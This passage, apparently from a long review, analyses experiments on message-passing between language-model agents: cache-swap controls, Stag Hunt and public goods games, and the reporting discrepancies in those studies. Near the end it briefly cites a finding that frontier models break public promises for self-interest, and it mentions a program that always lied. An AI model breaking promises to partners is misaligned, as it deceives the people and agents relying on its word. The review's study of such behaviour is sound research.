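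The small difference between real and swapped caches could mean that the channel carried no specific information, or that the receiver did not need it. To distinguish these possibilities, Cheng and colleagues gave the sender four invented facts and asked the receiver a multiple-choice question about them. Qwen3-8B was always right with the real cache, but was right only about 24% of the time with a cache containing irrelevant facts, which is close to chance.

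Accuracy fell to 11% when the receiver was given a cache from another question, because it often chose the answer that matched the other question's facts. A swapped message can therefore mislead the receiver, and when it does, the measured value of the real message includes the harm done by the swap.

C2C, another system, translates one model's cache into a form that a different model can use. In a test with the same invented facts, the receiver was right 23.0% of the time with the real cache, 22.7% with a cache from another question and 6.0% with zeros. The channel therefore carried no detectable information about the question, but an experimenter who compared the real cache only with zeros would have credited it with a 17-point benefit.

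### A decomposition on school mathematics

The two opposing effects that Zhang and Emu found on school mathematics problems come from splitting the total effect of communication in two:

real − none = (other problem − none) + (real − other problem).

For Qwen3-4B on the problem set, called GSM8K, this gives

−1.00 = −6.17 + 5.17 percentage points.

An experimenter who compared real messages only with swapped ones would report a 5.17-point benefit, even though the channel slightly lowered accuracy overall.

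The comparison with a message the receiver wrote for itself splits the gain again. The sender's message did 2.00 points worse, though this difference could be due to chance. A self-written message must therefore have beaten a message about another problem by 7.17 points, which gives

−1.00 = −6.17 + 7.17 − 2.00.

The parts vary greatly between models and tasks. The last row of the table comes from *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, in which Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) studied models that repeatedly revise a whole answer instead of writing it word by word. They gave two agents one fact each, and the receiver needed both to answer a science question.

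| Model and task | Total effect | Swapped message instead of none | Real message instead of swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| Dream-7B, science questions | +8.2 | −25.8 | +34.0 |

In the last row, the apparent value of the content is four times the benefit of communicating. Gazzaev and colleagues took each swapped message from a question with a different correct answer, so these messages may have steered the receiver towards a wrong answer.

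The GSM8K figures are uncertain. Zhang and Emu used 100 problems for the smaller model, with three runs each. Cheng and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 500 different problems with five runs each and found a gain of only 1.52 points from the right message. They found no difference for Qwen3-8B.

### Running the test in a cooperation game

All these audits use tasks in which both agents want the same correct answer. A cooperation game has no answer key, and this changes what a swap can reveal. Suppose senders plan to hunt stag in half of a set of one-shot, two-player Stag Hunts and hare in the other half, and their messages state their plans honestly. Receivers hunt stag 90% of the time after a stag message and 20% after a hare message. (These numbers are invented.)

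| | Real messages | Messages shuffled between games |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers who hunt stag | 55% | 55% |
| Games in which both players hunt stag | 45% | 27.5% |

Shuffling messages among the receivers doesn't change their cooperation rate, even though they respond strongly to what they read, because they still get the same mix of messages. The only change is that the two players' actions match less often. An experimenter who measured only the receivers' cooperation rate would wrongly conclude that the content had no effect.

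The sender also needs a plan before it writes. In a mathematics problem, the facts exist before the message does, but a language model may not settle on an action until the program asks for one. The experimenter can fix this by assigning each sender an action at random and having the program carry it out. Comparing the messages of stag and hare senders then tests signalling. Delivering a message from a sender with the opposite plan tests listening, and the effect on the receiver is

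*P*(stag | message from a stag sender) − *P*(stag | message from a hare sender).

This design works best in a one-shot game where only the sender writes. If both players talk, the program has to make the swap before the second player replies, or the reply may reveal what the first player wrote. In a repeated game, each player's history also has to show the messages that player saw. The sender may later refer to a promise that its partner never received.

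Buscemi and colleagues could run a simpler version with their existing program by replacing the random numbers with numbers that agents wrote in other games. If Mistral's cooperation stayed near 95%, the drop to 59% would be specific to random sequences, not a general result of receiving numbers that the partner did not write.

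## Whether the headline results replicate

The largest gain in these studies comes from the one-word Stag Hunt, but its size differs between versions of the paper. Madmoun and Lahlou, who presented the work at a computational linguistics conference in March 2026, report in the published abstract that the one-word channel raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. The second version of their preprint gives the same figure, but a later version gives 96.7%.

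### Two versions of the Stag Hunt result

| Group | Silent, both versions | Talking, second version | Talking, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models | 0.0% | 48.3% | 96.7% |
| Two pairs from the same model families | 52.2% | 50.0% | 100.0% |

Both versions show a large gain for groups of four different models, but only one shows any benefit from messages for the groups made up of pairs. The later version's abstract and results section do not explain the change.

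The payoffs help to show which version is right. Let *G* be the group cooperation rate and *I* the individual rate. With 10 points for a successful stag hunter and 3 for a hare hunter, a player's average total over three rounds is

3 × [10*G* + 3(1 − *I*)] = 30*G* + 9(1 − *I*).

*G* can't be higher than *I*, so if half of all choices were stag, the average could be at most 15 + 4.5 = 19.5 points. But the talking pairs in both versions averaged 30.0 points with no variation, which is possible in three rounds only if everyone hunts stag every time. Ten rounds in which everyone hunted hare would also give 30 points, and the silent prompt specified ten rounds, but the cooperation rate would then be 0%.

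After rounding, the later figures for talking groups are exactly twice the earlier ones, while the figures for silent groups did not change. A different denominator would explain both facts. Talking agents produce two outputs per round, a word and a hunting choice, and the prompts specify a field named "action" for each. If the earlier analysis divided stag choices by all actions, a talking group that always hunted stag would score 50%. Silent agents produce only one action per round, so their rate would be correct. This is an inference from the arithmetic and the prompts, and confirming it would require the game logs.

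Madmoun and Lahlou seem to have taken the 50% at face value at some point. In an appendix, they say the pairs benefited mainly because agents attempted cooperation only when it would succeed, not because they attempted it more often (the rate was already 52%). If that were right, the pairs would have hunted hare together in half the rounds and could not have averaged 30 points.

The higher figure is therefore probably correct and the peer-reviewed abstract wrong. El Mir and colleagues give the result as 96.7% in their June 2026 follow-up, but they reference the conference paper, which gives 48.3%.

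### What the follow-up repeated

In the follow-up's ordinary games, which had messages and no liar, the same four models reached a group cooperation rate of 77% and an individual rate of 89%. These rates are consistent with the average payoff El Mir and colleagues report, 8.0 points per round, since 10 × 0.77 + 3 × 0.11 ≈ 8.0.

Both rates are lower than 96.7%, but the experiments differed in several ways. The follow-up ran the models at a temperature of zero instead of 0.7, always gave each model the same seat, and used prompts that described the models as rational game-playing agents. It also left out the remarks that stag was the best collective outcome and hare the safe one. Games lasted five rounds instead of three, and cooperation declined as they went on. Over the first three rounds, the individual rate averaged about 92%, so the original result for games with messages replicates reasonably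 well.

The follow-up had no silent condition, so it did not retest the 0% baseline. The baseline is the more doubtful half of the comparison because it can change a lot with the prompt and the models. Rerunning both conditions with 30 three-round games each would take about 1,100 model calls.

### The test on GPT-4o and o1-preview

Madmoun and Lahlou also write that they validated their findings on frontier models, which showed "identical patterns". They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o1-preview on the public goods game with punishment, not the Stag Hunt. Without messages, the cooperation rate was 0.0% and the average payoff was 192.1 tokens. With messages, they were 100.0% and 480.0 tokens.

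The multiplier was 4.0, so each of the four players got back exactly what they contributed, and the game was not a social dilemma. The result therefore can't support the paper's conclusion that social dilemmas remain hard for frontier models without communication.

The 0.0% is also hard to interpret. The paper reports the same rate for the groups with neutral lessons, which contributed a good deal, so 0.0% does not necessarily mean the silent agents kept everything. The appendix pools the three models into one rate and doesn't give the number of games. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview, so other researchers can't rerun the games that used it. The four models in the Stag Hunt have downloadable weights, which makes that experiment much easier to repeat.

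### The missing rounds in the public goods game

The payoff of 480 tokens does not fit the game the paper describes. If all four players contribute 20 tokens, the program multiplies the 80 tokens by four and returns 80 to each player. Ten rounds would pay each player 800 tokens, and 480 is the payoff for six rounds.

A shorter game is a more likely explanation for the difference than punishment. One of the paper's printed lessons refers to a six-round public goods game, although the rules in the appendix list only three-round and ten-round versions. Punishment could also account for the difference, but only if agents destroyed 320 tokens per player in groups where everyone had contributed everything. This would have had to happen twice, because the open models also averaged exactly 480.0 when they could talk at this multiplier.

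The number of rounds affects how to interpret the paper's most interesting result about messages, which is that communication raised contributions but lowered average payoffs at the 1.6 multiplier. Only punishment can explain the lower payoffs if both conditions lasted ten rounds, but they may simply reflect fewer rounds if the games with communication were shorter.

As a check, the loss to punishment can be calculated from the published averages. If players contribute an average of *c* tokens, each earns an average of 20 + (*m* − 1)*c* per round before punishment. Subtracting the reported payoff per round from this amount gives the loss, which includes both the tokens spent on punishment and the tokens it destroyed.

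| | 1.6, silent | 1.6, talking | 4.0, silent | 4.0, talking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution rate | 48% | 71% | 55% | 100% |
| Reported average payoff | 184.4 | 127.5 | 457.9 | 480.0 |
| Payoff per round before punishment | 25.8 | 28.5 | 53.0 | 80.0 |
| Loss to punishment per round if the game lasted 10 rounds | 7.3 | 15.8 | 7.2 | 32.0 |
| Loss to punishment per round if the game lasted 6 rounds | Impossible | 7.3 | Impossible | 0.0 |

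The silent games must have lasted more than six rounds, because players couldn't have earned the reported payoffs in six, even without punishment. The payoffs in the talking games fit six rounds well. If those games did last six rounds, agents who all contributed everything would have punished nobody, and punishment would have cost nearly the same amount per round in the other three conditions.

If the silent games lasted ten rounds and the talking games six, messages at the 1.6 multiplier raised the average payoff per round from 18.4 to 21.3 tokens, or about 15%. Madmoun and Lahlou would then have no fall in payoffs to explain. Average contributions may also be higher in the talking games simply because those games leave out the later rounds, since contributions declined over the ten rounds in the paper's training experiments.

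This reconstruction is an inference, and it assumes that the contribution rate is the share of all tokens that players put in the pot. Anyone with the logs could quickly check it by counting the rounds in each condition.

### How the choice of outcome changes the verdict

The public goods results look like a success when measured by contributions, a failure by total payoffs, and possibly a modest success by payoffs per round. In the Stag Hunt, the conclusion depends on whether the cooperation rate counts individual choices or whole groups. If three players hunt stag and one hunts hare in every round, the individual rate is 75% and the group rate is 0%.

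It is unclear from the paper's table of Stag Hunt results whether the rates are individual or group rates. The silent pairs had a rate of 52.2% and averaged 17.9 points. By the formula above, if 52.2% is the individual rate, the group rate was about 45%. If it is the group rate, about 75% of individual choices were stag.

The same ambiguity affects the 0% for silent groups of different models. If it is an individual rate, no agent ever chose stag. If it is a group rate, all but one of the agents might have chosen stag in every round. Messages would then have had to change only the remaining agent's choice, which is a much smaller effect than a rise from 0% to 96.7% suggests. The average payoff of these groups would show which rate was reported, because it equals 9(1 − *I*) when *G* is zero.

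A baseline of 0% also distorts comparisons between experiments, because messages can't lower the rate and have the most room to raise it. The mixed groups gained 96.7 points and the pairs gained 47.8, but the pairs reached 100%, so they couldn't have gained more. The difference between the two gains therefore doesn't show that messages work better in mixed groups.

How an experiment handles unreadable replies can also affect the result. Han and colleagues ask the model again up to twice and then record a defection, which can only lower the measured cooperation rate. El Mir and colleagues ask again once and then exclude the round. They note that some models used the message format when asked for an action, or the reverse. Silent agents have only one format and can't make this mistake, so counting such replies as defections would make messages look less effective when talking and silent agents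 are compared.

### How many independent observations there are

Each condition in the follow-up has 400 individual choices, but they come from 100 rounds in 20 games, and choices within a game are not independent. If the 100 rounds were independent, the group rate of 77% would have a margin of error of about 8 points. El Mir and colleagues report a margin of 13 points, roughly what 40 independent rounds would give.

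If the 96.7% rate in the original Stag Hunt is a group rate and there were 30 games, then three of 90 rounds failed. All three failures could come from one group that never coordinated, which would suggest that messages occasionally fail completely. They could also come from three groups that each failed once, which would suggest that messages nearly always work, with some noise.

Studies with far more data can also have few observations per comparison. Han and colleagues recorded 200,000 decisions, but these come from 10,000 games, with ten for each combination of model, language, payoff scale and personality pair. Tewolde and colleagues collected more than 50,000 decisions for CoopEval, their benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, but repeated each combination only three times. They caution that individual combinations may not give significant results and base their conclusions on aggregates.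 Lorè and colleagues ran 100 independent games per combination, which makes their design stronger in this respect.

More games with the same models can't show whether a result holds for language models in general. The sample size for that claim is closer to the number of models, and most message experiments use four to six. The same model may also behave differently in another group. In four-player groups with a liar, GPT-4o switched permanently to hare in all 27 games in which it was not the liar. In groups of five and six, it did so in 10 of 27. Part of this gap may come from the counting rule, because the first figure includes games in which GPT-4o hunted hare before anyone had lied.

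*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checks on whether findings survive changes to the setup. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it varies the same three prompt features as Ye and colleagues. An audit of a message experiment would have to compare silent and talking agents again under each variation, since a new prompt can affect the two groups by different amounts.

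### Games the models already know

The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt appear in many textbooks and articles, so a model may recall the standard answer instead of working it out. The models in CoopEval did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the game's simplicity or its frequency in training data helped.

Madmoun and Lahlou's prompts name the Stag Hunt, and the message-writing prompt also calls the word "cheap talk". Only the talking agents see this term, which game theorists use when explaining how players can coordinate on the stag. A model that has learned the textbook account could follow it without considering how likely its partners are to cooperate.

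Lorè and colleagues didn't name the games in their prompts, but a model could still recognise the payoffs. A stricter test would describe the Stag Hunt as an unfamiliar task, with new action names and unusual payoffs, and run it with and without messages. If the gain from messages were smaller in this version, familiarity with the game would probably account for some of the original gain.

### Newer models without messages

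Several studies from 2026 test whether earlier findings about cooperation hold for newer models. Most of them do not let the agents talk, but they show how much the agents cooperate without messages, and therefore how much difference messages could make.

CoopEval's newer models defected in nearly every one-shot dilemma, whereas GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time. Experiments that found messages helpful or harmful for GPT-4o therefore started from a higher rate of cooperation than newer models show. The silent agents' reasoning also contained almost no arguments from trust or the common good, except in a few replies by Gemini 3 Flash.

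Tewolde and colleagues then tested four ways to make cooperation more rewarding: repeating the game, showing players' reputations, letting players delegate their choice to a mediator, and letting them agree to contracts that transfer points. On the benchmark's scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates), average payoffs rose from 0.07 to 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediators and 0.80 with contracts. The two versions of reputation reached only 0.23 and 0.32. The four mechanisms did not include free, non-binding messages, so these results don't show whether talk alone would get a model that otherwise always defects to cooperate.

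Newer models cooperate much more in repeated games, but their cooperation rates vary widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) gave 25 models from seven providers the same ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with abstract labels for the actions. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 56.8% of the time, and in the paper's example it kept cooperating through round nine and defected in round ten. If these rates held in the no-message condition, messages could raise cooperation by at most 98.5 percentage points for GPT-5 Nano and 28.5 for Claude Opus 4.6.

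*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used four newer models to repeat an earlier study of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma instead of choosing actions. It wrote 25 strategies for each of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and then turned them into code. The strategies played 1,000-round matches, and a simulation of natural selection among 12 agents ran until only one attitude was left.

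When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, the cooperative one won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style. The neutral attitude won most often in the other two, but neutral strategies also cooperated almost always with cooperative partners. The earlier finding of a cooperative bias therefore replicated with different models.

When the models critiqued and revised their strategies before playing, the share of simulations won by the cooperative attitude rose from 48% with GPT-4o to 70% with GPT-5.4 Mini, but fell from 51% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 39% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider matters more than the generation, though only two providers have both an older and a newer model in the comparison. Each condition had 500 simulations, all using the same 75 strategies, so the results are precise for those strategies but add no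 evidence about what the model would write another time.

Aggressive strategies from Gemini 2.5 Flash won 77% of simulations in one condition, but they started with eight of the 12 agents, so they would have won 67% by chance.

### Message results on newer models

A few experiments have let newer models talk. The table leaves out those that used only older or small open models.

| Study | Newer models | Silent comparison | Result with messages |
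|---|---|---|---|
| El Mir and colleagues, Stag Hunt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | Gain not measured |
| Seyedin and colleagues, public goods | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | With public messages, Claude's average contribution rose from 10 to 20 tokens and Gemini's from 5.6 to 15 |
| Buscemi and colleagues, four two-player games | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | Final-round cooperation rose in repeated games |
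| *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, conflict game | GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet, Gemini | Yes | War fell from 65% to 42.5% of games |
| *Playing Against the Machine*, repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | GPT-5.2 with human partners | Yes | People cooperated in 84% to 85% of rounds instead of 49% |

Allowing messages increased cooperation in all four experiments that included a condition without them, so the general finding is not limited to older models. But these experiments provide little evidence that newer models respond to what other agents write. In the conflict game, the whole difference appeared before any agent had read a message, and in the experiment with people, the large change was in human behaviour.

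Messages also change when researchers switch models. In the conflict game, GPT-5 proposed rules, GPT-5 Mini repeated reciprocal pledges, Claude Sonnet wrote about trust and partnership, and Gemini most often stressed collective gains. A replication with another model therefore changes both the receiver and the text it receives. An experimenter could separate these effects by giving every model the same recorded messages.

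Newer models may also be less reliable senders. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) is subtitled "Frontier LLMs easily break public promises for self-interest". If their partners learn this during a repeated game, an early gain from messages could fade, as it did when El Mir and colleagues added a program that always lied.

None of the experiments in the table used the leading models of autumn 2026, and none tested whether messages can overcome the near-total defection that Tewolde and colleagues found in one-shot dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues' code is public and includes a condition that leaves each game unchanged. Adding a message round and a private-note control to that condition would test cheap talk on newer models in games where the rate of cooperation without messages is known.
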